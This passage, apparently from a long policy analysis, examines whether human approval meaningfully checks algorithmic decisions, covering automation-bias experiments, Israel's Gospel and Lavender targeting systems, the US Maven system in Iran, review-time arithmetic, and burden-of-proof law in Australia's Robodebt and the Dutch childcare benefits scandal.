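Green proposes banning some uses of algorithms outright and requiring agencies to justify any others before adopting them. An agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and that people can in fact oversee it. It would test this oversight on laypeople first and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it once the system was in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case.

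The proposal does not depend on all of Green's pessimistic claims. Green argues that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, so checking an algorithm is harder than making the prediction oneself. This is persuasive if the checker has only the data the algorithm had, but much less so if the checker can obtain new facts, as Australian officers did when they asked an employer for pay records. Green also acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that when the score on the screen was wrong, the staff, who also had the report itself to judge by, overrode many of the errors.

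### Explanations and time pressure in newer studies

Later experiments support Green's warning about explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions clearly more often than incorrect ones. Those who also saw explanations relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the Israeli result, in which more detail made officers as willing to act on the system's recommendations as on their colleagues'.

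The evidence on time pressure points the same way in several fields. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it in pathology, using a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 20 per cent, the AI suggests 40 and the final estimate is 30, the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Among 28 participants, the average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. This modest increase does not show whether the additional reliance was a mistake. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers, assumes that time pressure increases reliance, citing seven earlier studies, and uses a short deadline to test whether its new measure of reliance works.

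### Why the results clash, and what a survey cannot reproduce

Green writes that the great majority of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably, while the Dutch and Israeli experiments found no automation bias. Much of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things. The Dutch and Israeli studies tested whether people prefer a machine's advice to a person's and found that they did not. The West Point study also measured how often people accepted advice they could have seen was wrong. Cadets did so about one time in twelve, and members of the public more than one time in six.

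In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which Green lists as one of the few measures that seem to help people work with algorithms. A commander who receives a target nomination from software sees the machine's answer first, so these experiments may understate how much such a commander would defer.

The experiments may also understate how much people defer because the machines' advice was poor. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, and ten rounds are too few for people to get used to it. An approver who has seen several hundred good nominations in a row has good reason to look less closely at the next one.

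The seven-second limit was severe, but it applied equally to those who agreed and those who disagreed. In an office with a processing quota, refusing usually takes longer than approving, because it requires looking for evidence or writing down reasons. Nobody in these experiments had a superior who counted completed cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that people who must account for their decisions show less automation bias, but presumably they look harder only if they have to explain mistakes rather than a shortfall in completed cases.

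Participants could also disagree with the machine without facing any consequences. Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer who by her own account recognised false debts but could not stop them, would probably have done very well in a test for automation bias. She would also count as a successful safeguard in a survey that records only what people think of the advice.

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the most serious failure in targeting occurs even earlier. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. The article maintains that if an organisation values speed and volume above deliberation, its software will narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice. The article does not measure this effect, but surveys of this type could not detect it if it existed, because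 the researcher decides which options everyone sees.

Discussing their own results, Kahn and colleagues say that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than the individual operator. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Such an experiment could put a known number of false nominations into a queue of several hundred, have a superior demand a daily total from half of the teams, and require extra work for each refusal. If the teams with a quota let more false nominations through, but their members could still identify the false ones when asked privately afterwards, the cause would be pressure rather than misplaced trust in the machine.

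## What is known about human approval in AI target generation

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with officers who approve real targets. The evidence about them comes from official statements, a few officers who spoke under their own names, anonymous soldiers, documents that became public by accident, and researchers who inferred how the software works without access to it.

Official statements reliably describe what the rules require, but a government has an interest in saying that its officers follow them. Anonymous soldiers may know firsthand what happens in practice, but outsiders cannot check where they served or whether their unit was typical. Officers who praised a tool in public before it became controversial may have exaggerated its power, though they had little reason to invent anything embarrassing.

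### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as possible targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say they first used it in an operation in 2021. By their account, it combines data from separate databases and suggests objects for an intelligence analyst to examine more closely because they may be linked to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024), which studied the tools from outside, says the press has linked the Gospel to targets including tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian buildings that the army reportedly attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

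The best evidence of the Gospel's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. In a 2023 interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, he said the machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had at times created only 50 a year in Gaza. He was comparing a war with quiet periods, so the software does not account for all of the increase. He did not say how many of the 100 targets were correct.

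In November 2023, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people that the army set up in 2019 to speed up target generation with AI. This person said the staff worked through a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former officer said someone would look over each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it. Robodebt's managers also counted completed reviews, although a wrong debt could at least come to light when the recipient complained.

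The magazine collected figures for targets attacked in five Israeli operations in Gaza, from which the daily rates follow.

| Operation | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value in 2014 and 2021, when it was attacking 100 to 200 targets a day. The Gospel only partly explains why this did not happen in 2023. The IDF already had the tool in 2021, when the daily rate was no higher than in 2008 or 2012. In 2023 the IDF also chose to attack more kinds of building. By its count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets.

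### Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the magazine's second investigation, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. (The AI Incident Database reproduces most of the text.) They said that Lavender, a system for identifying people as potential targets, drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

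Human Rights Watch inferred the probable method, positive unlabelled learning, from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. It believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or one based on the same technology. In this method, developers give a program a list of known militants and a much larger list of people whose status they do not know. The program learns which characteristics are more common among the known militants and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those militants. The commander's book mentions characteristics such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

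The larger list contains no confirmed civilians, so the developers cannot use it to calculate how often the program flags the wrong person. For that, someone has to investigate a sample of the flagged people. The officers told Abraham that intelligence staff investigated several hundred and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war.

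Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians, most of them as junior militants. If 10 per cent of these flags were wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone could put the number anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000.

A more serious problem is that the army did not always use the same threshold. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 10,000 people, 30 per cent of them wrongly. The list then contains 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 errors among 30,000 people, or about 17 per cent, although the army's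 sample, taken at the strict threshold, would still have shown 10 per cent.

Another figure suggests that the longest list was less accurate than the sample. According to +972, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if all of them were on the list, about 7,000 of the 37,000 people on it, or 19 per cent, would not have been Hamas members. Some of these may have belonged to Islamic Jihad, the other group that Lavender was meant to find.

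### The 20-second check

Several officers told Abraham that before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, the only identity check they had to make was whether the target was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said listening to a voice was enough for this check. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers had checked more at first, he said, but they stopped the extra checks when the system proved right most of the time.

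One anonymous officer gave the figure of 20 seconds, which refers to the identity check, not the whole approval of a strike. The strike still depended on an estimate of how many civilians it would kill. Another officer said that verification was worth an analyst's time when the target was a senior commander.

The check for a male voice could catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had passed his phone to another man. The check would also miss a man who shared a militant's name, or a policeman whose calls resembled a militant's. Listening to the recording for longer would hardly have helped in these cases, since a male voice does not reveal whether the speaker belongs to Hamas. Officers would have needed other evidence, but they said nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence or find out why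 the machine had marked the person.

The volume of cases does not seem to have forced B. to be so quick, since by his own numbers, sixty checks of 20 seconds each took 20 minutes a day. The procedure he described did not require longer checks, and he presumably spent the rest of his shift on other work.

It is also unclear whether this is automation bias. One source said the army treated mistakes "statistically", so that an officer who was unsure about one person could rely on the system being right in general. Another defended accepting the errors because there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If these accounts are accurate, the army knew the approximate error rate and accepted it, and an officer may have followed that policy without trusting the machine.

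### Pressure for more targets

B. told Abraham that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army lowered the threshold for attack. Another source once added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that high-ranking people did not make such decisions.

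These officers describe pressure and a preference for volume rather than a fixed processing quota. The pressure may have had the same effect as a quota, but in a different way. In Robodebt, the number of mismatches was fixed, and the department dropped the human check to get through them. In B.'s account, whenever officers ran short of cases, they could create more by changing the definition of a case.

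A press account also describes pressure from the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets. This is a second-hand report of a closed meeting. If accurate, it is evidence of political impatience, but also of an approval process that was still limiting the bombing at that point.

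### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF says two of the main claims in the press are completely false, namely that its tools select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It says a standing procedure, binding on all its intelligence officers, allows only a trained and authorised human analyst to identify a target. Under this procedure, the analyst must examine the basis for a suggestion from the Gospel and consider additional information where relevant, and a second authorised officer must then approve the identification.

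An operational commander, rather than the people who identify targets, decides whether to strike. The commander first hears from other specialists and must weigh the military advantage of each individual strike against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says that its rules forbid approving strikes by category and that the tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain.

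The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people the army may attack. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, and it rejected any suggestion of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a Washington Post article carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

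A good argument supports this position. Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides its equipment among civilians, so analysts must search an enormous amount of material with or without software. Analysts working by hand also confuse people who share a name, and a tool that puts an old address beside a new one may reveal the mistake. The six officers are a tiny part of a large army and may have served in units that broke the rules. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation.

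### How far the two accounts can be reconciled

In much of the disagreement, one side describes the rules and the other describes practice. A standing order may require an independent examination while officers under pressure listen to a voice for 20 seconds. Similarly, the Dutch Benefits department had to give parents a second chance to send in documents, but for years it did not do so in its intensive checks.

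The IDF says it has no system that predicts whether someone is a militant, but this is hard to reconcile with what one of its own officers said publicly. In the February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". According to Abraham, who obtained footage and slides, the officer said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The IDF's claim could still be true if it had stopped using the tool or does not count a similarity score as a prediction. The same officer stressed that people made the final decisions, which supports the other half of the IDF's account.

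The IDF's descriptions of the Gospel have also changed in emphasis. On 2 November 2023, an IDF spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF now says the tools do not generate targets on their own. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which presents the two sides' accounts together, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

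The officers also disagree about timing. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Others said that the permission to adopt Lavender's lists came after about two weeks, and that some weeks later the tracking systems came to include everyone it had marked. These accounts cannot all be exactly right. The differences may reflect different units or faulty memories, and they make it impossible to say how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

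Good evidence shows that Israel used software that scored people and suggested buildings, and that this greatly increased the number of potential targets. The claim that officers skipped the required examination is plausible and comes from several people, but all of them are anonymous. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the tools seem to have helped speed more than accuracy, and that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

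### Estimates of civilian harm

After the identity check, whoever approved a strike relied on a second number, the expected civilian deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after a week, which made it difficult to attack when the whole family was at home, and that it later rose again. The IDF denies setting such limits by category.

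The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* fairly argues that calculating civilian harm does not prove an intention to cause it, and the sources themselves say the calculation sometimes stopped a strike. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told The Media Line, the news agency whose article the paper carried, that such software can also suggest a different weapon or angle of attack to direct the blast towards open ground instead of the next building. But how much a limit on civilian harm restrains an army depends on how high the limit is and how accurate the estimate is.

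Data that became public by accident raises doubts about that accuracy. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included information on civilians' movements and population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army had used the data, but if commanders relied on such figures, their precise-looking number for a house may have left out several displaced families sheltering there.

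### Testimony since 2024

In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony. In an article also titled *NAZA*, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The soldiers insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation by the state. The directors had used some of the interviews in earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the 2024 sources.

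One officer knew in real time, in hundreds of cases, that a family was at home. He could hear a man talking to his wife, a television or a crying baby, and he cleared the strike. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." His approval was informed, and if his account is true, a fuller file or another half hour would not have changed the result, because he believed his superiors wanted the strikes to go ahead.

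Ben Daniel, writing in +972 in November 2026, argues that a person's signature on each strike reveals little about a campaign of thousands of strikes. He contends that approving them one at a time made mass bombing look like a series of lawful decisions. His language is partisan, but his point about cumulative deaths does not depend on it. If every strike may kill up to 15 civilians and a commander approves 1,000 strikes, the limit permits up to 15,000 civilian deaths, even though no single approval covers more than 15.

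The military last updated its account of the two tools on 19 October 2026 and still says that neither can be the sole basis for a target. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law, but that analysis is also an outside assessment.

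### The Maven Smart System

The main American system, the Maven Smart System built by Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes the system as a platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. NATO bought a version for its operational command in 2025.

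Maven does not formally remove any of the human steps in American targeting. Staff still check the intelligence, lawyers advise and a commander approves. The software brings the data for these steps together, so staff no longer have to copy coordinates from one program to another.

The best-known figures on staffing come from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that with Maven, about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, compared with two hours if 2,000 people shared it. Much of the saving may come from software doing clerical work,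 but the figures do not show how much came from reduced checking.

A soldier in the corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Even two minutes is only enough for a quick look at a file that others have prepared, so the quality of the check depends largely on their work.

### The war in Iran

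The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post for a similar first-day figure, but attributes the strikes to the US military alone. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

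A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a commander could have had longer to consider each, because planners prepare the opening day of a war in advance and many of the files were probably months or years old. The monthly total is more informative, because an army that keeps up the pace has to find new targets while it fights. Thirteen thousand targets in 30 days is about 430 a day, nearly the same as in Gaza in the autumn of 2023.

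The large part that AI-assisted software played in the campaign is therefore well documented. But "supported" could mean that Maven found a target or only that it displayed one an analyst had found years earlier, and none of these totals distinguishes between the two.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's opinion and does not establish that software proposed the school as a target.

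Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen software unit, said in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that everyone from headquarters to pilots now had the same system with the same data. Shared data can help an approver who wants to check a nomination, but it can also mean that the second and third people to look at a target see the same mistake as the first.

Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, said that armed forces were using such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics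 warn*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. These judgements are informed, but none measures how long anyone spent on a target.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines an earlier US campaign in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This counts against the claim that such tools automatically protect civilians. It does not show that the AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

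### The arithmetic of review

Reviewing 100 targets at 20 seconds each takes one person about 33 minutes. At half an hour each, it takes 50 staff hours, or more than six people working eight-hour shifts. If two people must examine each target independently, as the IDF's rules appear to require, the staff time doubles in both cases.

When the number of nominated targets rises but the number of reviewers does not, the time available to review each target falls in proportion. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts, for example, have a total of 80 hours a day to divide among all the nominations.

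| Nominations per day | Time available for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 hours |
| 100 | 48 minutes |
| 430 | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 | just under 5 minutes |

If the reviewers insist on half an hour per case, they can finish 160 cases a day. With 430 arriving, the queue grows by 270 a day and reaches 1,890 after a week. A welfare office can let the queue grow, though the people waiting suffer for it. In a war, the person may have left the building by the time a reviewer opens the file, so commanders will be tempted to shorten the check, skip it for some targets or let the software discard the rest.

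Shorter checks let more mistakes through. Suppose that 10 per cent of the 430 daily nominations are wrong and, using invented detection rates, that a half-hour check catches 80 per cent of the errors while a 20-second check catches 10 per cent. About 9 wrong nominations a day would then get through the long check, and 39 would get through the short one. Over 35 days, the totals would be roughly 300 and 1,350. The short check would do even worse on errors it cannot detect at all, such as a phone passed from father to son.

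An army could also add reviewers. Reviewing each of Lavender's 37,000 names for half an hour would take 18,500 staff hours, which 300 analysts working eight hours a day could complete in under eight days. The Targets Administrative Division alone had several hundred staff, though the analysts had other duties. Half an hour is also far less than the old procedure took, because an officer had to establish a person's rank, home and movements. Still, this estimate weakens the argument that the army had no time during the war for more than a glance at each name. It could have made time by striking fewer junior militants or striking them later.

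Checking a random sample takes less time. With 430 nominations a day, spending half an hour on one in ten takes 21.5 hours. This would show whether the error rate was rising, for instance after someone lowered the threshold, but it would protect only the people in the sample.

### Time, information and authority

Real human sign-off requires all three. The evidence on each varies considerably between the systems.

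| | Time | Information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Former staff describe quick checklist work; the IDF requires a thorough examination | The IDF says analysts examine the sources behind a suggestion | Formally yes, but one former member of staff felt judged by the number of targets |
| Lavender, junior suspects | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; the IDF requires an independent examination | Reportedly the person's voice, with no duty to look at the raw intelligence | Formally yes, but officers say they had to treat the flag much like an order |
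| Maven in Iran | No figures for individual approvals | Data from many sources on one platform; unclear what each approver opened | A commander decides; the consequences of refusing are unknown |

If the officers' testimony is accurate, their approval of Lavender's junior targets was nominal in at least two respects, because they had too little time and too little information to assess each target. It is harder to judge whether they had the authority to reject one. They were not required to check targets but may have been allowed to, and none of the quoted officers describes what happened to someone who refused a target. The man who added 1,200 people to the tracking system evidently had plenty of freedom to add targets.

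The evidence on the Gospel is thinner and partly older, since some of the sources had left before the 2023 war. There is not enough evidence on Maven in Iran to say whether the approvals were real or nominal. Careful review is possible at a high tempo if enough people do it, but neither the totals nor the published rules show how many did.

### What remains secret

Neither Israel nor the United States has published how many nominations its reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each or how often a rejected target was nominated again. The tools' error rates at the thresholds used in combat are also secret, as are the data behind individual flags. Outsiders do not know which Israeli strikes began with a suggestion from Lavender or the Gospel. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the Israeli army used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them.

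Disclosing some of this would help an enemy. For example, a militant who learned that changing phones often raised his score would keep the same phone. But disclosing the median review time and the share of nominations refused would reveal much less, and the software may already record both. The refusal rate alone does not show whether reviewers catch the mistakes, so someone would also have to independently re-examine a sample of the approved targets.

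## Who bears the burden of proof in welfare law and in the law of war

The party that bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence and loses if it is missing. In Australian welfare law and in the law of war, that party is the state. Under Australian welfare law, it may not claim a debt without proof, and under the law of war, it must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Dutch law required parents to prove their childcare costs, so the legal dispute there was about how much of their benefit parents should lose when some of the proof was missing.

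### When an Australian official could raise a debt

Australian law tied working-age benefits to a person's actual income in each fortnight, and a debt arose only if the person had received more than that income allowed. In *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, Carney (2018) explained why averaged income could not establish that someone had been overpaid. The government conceded the point well over a year later. Carney, a law professor, was not a neutral observer, because he had helped find Robodebt unlawful as a part-time member of the federal tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions.

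Neither side formally bears a burden of proof in these cases. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Federal Court held that officials must be satisfied of the relevant facts. If the evidence leaves them undecided, the result depends on the decision they are making. An official who is not satisfied that a pension should stop must let it continue. Raising a debt is a new decision, so an official who is unsure whether the debt exists, or how large it is, cannot raise it. Carney calls this a "practical" onus on the department.

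One passage in *McDonald* could have helped the department. Under it, a decision-maker may draw an unfavourable conclusion when a person offers no evidence of facts that only they know. Recipients know where they worked, but employers and banks also had records of their earnings, often better than the recipients' own, and the department could compel them to hand these over.

A statute also let the department act on data matches after writing to the person and allowing 28 days for a reply. Carney argued that the ordinary rules on debts still applied, apart from a small exception for overpayments made during those 28 days.

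Carney had two objections to using averages as proof. His first, mathematical objection was that an average can't establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless their income was constant. Carney (2026) writes in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that fewer than one in ten clients had a stable income, according to the department's own data. In cases that the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined in 2017, one debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 when it was recalculated, and another fell from A$3,777.43 to nothing.

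The second objection concerned the standard of proof. Officials had to find that a debt more likely than not existed. Under a High Court principle known as *Briginshaw*, that finding requires stronger evidence if the allegation is serious or its consequences are grave. Carney considered averaged income far too weak as evidence for a debt claim against people who lived on benefits.

### What the government conceded in Amato's case

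Deanna Amato received benefits as a student. Centrelink averaged her income for 2011–12, decided that she had under-reported it from April to June 2012, and sent eight letters to an address she had left. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to report her move. She found out about the A$2,754 debt when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink asked her former employer and bank for records only after she went to the Federal Court, and then reduced the overpayment to A$1.48.

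In Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), her lawyers argued that averaging was unlawful and that the department could not make people prove they owed nothing, since failing to respond is not evidence of a debt. They also challenged the penalty and the seizure of the refund. On 25 November 2019, before the hearing, the government conceded in a letter to the court that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure had been unlawful in her case. Victoria Legal Aid's list of the concessions does not include the argument about the burden of proof.

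Justice Davies made orders two days later with both sides' consent. According to The Canberra Times' *'Irrational': Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders stated that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly over the year. Her fortnightly declarations suggested she had not. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", which means roughly that no reasonable official could have reached it on that evidence.

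The government lost the Robodebt case without a judge hearing the two sides argue. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) lists the reversed burden of proof as one of Robodebt's three legal errors, along with averaging and the wrong standard of proof. The court's orders support this scholarly conclusion only indirectly. If the averaged income figure proves nothing and the person's declarations contradict it, the person's failure to answer a letter does not make it proof.

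### The class action and its two settlements

Katherine Prygodicz and five others sued on behalf of a group of about 648,000 people. By July 2020 the government had admitted that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence of a steady income. It still denied that it had been negligent or had to make restitution, arguing that some of the people had owed money even though it had calculated their debts on an invalid basis. The parties settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the government admitted no liability.

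Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, had to decide whether the settlement was fair and reasonable, not who would have won. With the government's consent, the court also declared debt decisions invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income, the department assumed a higher income than the person had declared, it obtained that figure by averaging, and it had only tax data to support it. The declaration did not rule out averaging where other evidence showed regular pay.

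Murphy came close to addressing the burden of proof in the reasons for approving the settlement. The judge called it fundamental that a debt must have a proper basis in law before the state demands payment, and pointed to the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and recipients. The government could have had a court settle the matter years earlier. By May 2017, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging, but the government had neither appealed nor changed the scheme.

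About 202,000 members of the group got no money from this settlement. The department had largely calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements they sent in after receiving a Robodebt letter. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful process tainted these debts too, but Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial. On that view, the department may lawfully ask about a mismatch, and its error was to treat the lack of an answer as proof.

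The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the applicants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the group tried to appeal against the approval of the first settlement so they could claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. Mediation led to a second settlement in September 2025.

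In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the settlement scheme. Beach set aside the orders that had approved the earlier deal but left the 2021 declarations on averaging in place. Beach called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration", but the misfeasance claim never went to trial.

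The second settlement also places a burden of proof on some claimants. People from whom the government recovered money on an averaged debt can generally get A$1,750 without submitting evidence. Those who never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them a loss. Anyone who wants a larger, individually assessed sum has to document the harm.

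### How the Dutch Council of State changed its reading

Dutch judges had to decide what followed if parents could prove only part of what the law required. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the later self-examination by the Council of State (Raad van State), distinguishes three situations: the parent proves nothing, proves some of the childcare costs, or proves some of the parental contribution. The all-or-nothing rule imposed full repayment in all three, although this is easiest to defend when the parent proves nothing.

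The Council endorsed this rule in 2011. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who headed its judicial division, attributes the decision to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. Until 2019 the judges regarded the law as mandatory, so they believed they could not consider whether the result was proportionate. Van Ettekoven concedes that they stayed in a "strict groove" for a long time and could have helped to correct the failures of legislators and the tax authority sooner.

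On 23 October 2019 the Council changed course in two rulings. The first reinterpreted the Childcare Act so that a parent who had paid only part of the contribution could still receive a proportionate benefit. The second required the Benefits department to weigh the parent's interests as well (annotated in Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020). The judges explained that they had learned from the many cases before them over the years how serious and widespread the financial consequences were.

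That explanation is not fully convincing. Each file showed a demand for thousands of euros over a small shortfall, and the second parliamentary inquiry found that the courts had known of the devastating results. The Council also reversed itself by rereading the existing law, without waiting for parliament to amend it, which it could not have done if the text had left no choice. Van Ettekoven's account is therefore better evidence of how the judges understood their task than of what the law required.

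The 2020 parliamentary inquiry had asked the Council of State to examine its own role, and an outside committee under Henk Kummeling, rector of Utrecht University, supervised the work. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the Council regretted not abandoning the strict line sooner.

After the reversal, parents still had to prove their costs, but they had to repay less if they could not. Under a proportionate rule, the parent Scheltema describes would repay about €265 instead of €10,000.

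*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) attributes both welfare scandals partly to weak control by parliaments and courts. The courts' roles were very different, though. In Australia the government avoided a court ruling on averaging for years, while Dutch judges could have rejected the strict reading in many cases but upheld it for eight years.

### Doubt and verification in the law of war

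The most important treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". This resembles the rule in *McDonald* that a decision-maker who remains unsure may not act against the person. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for places civilians normally use, such as houses and schools.

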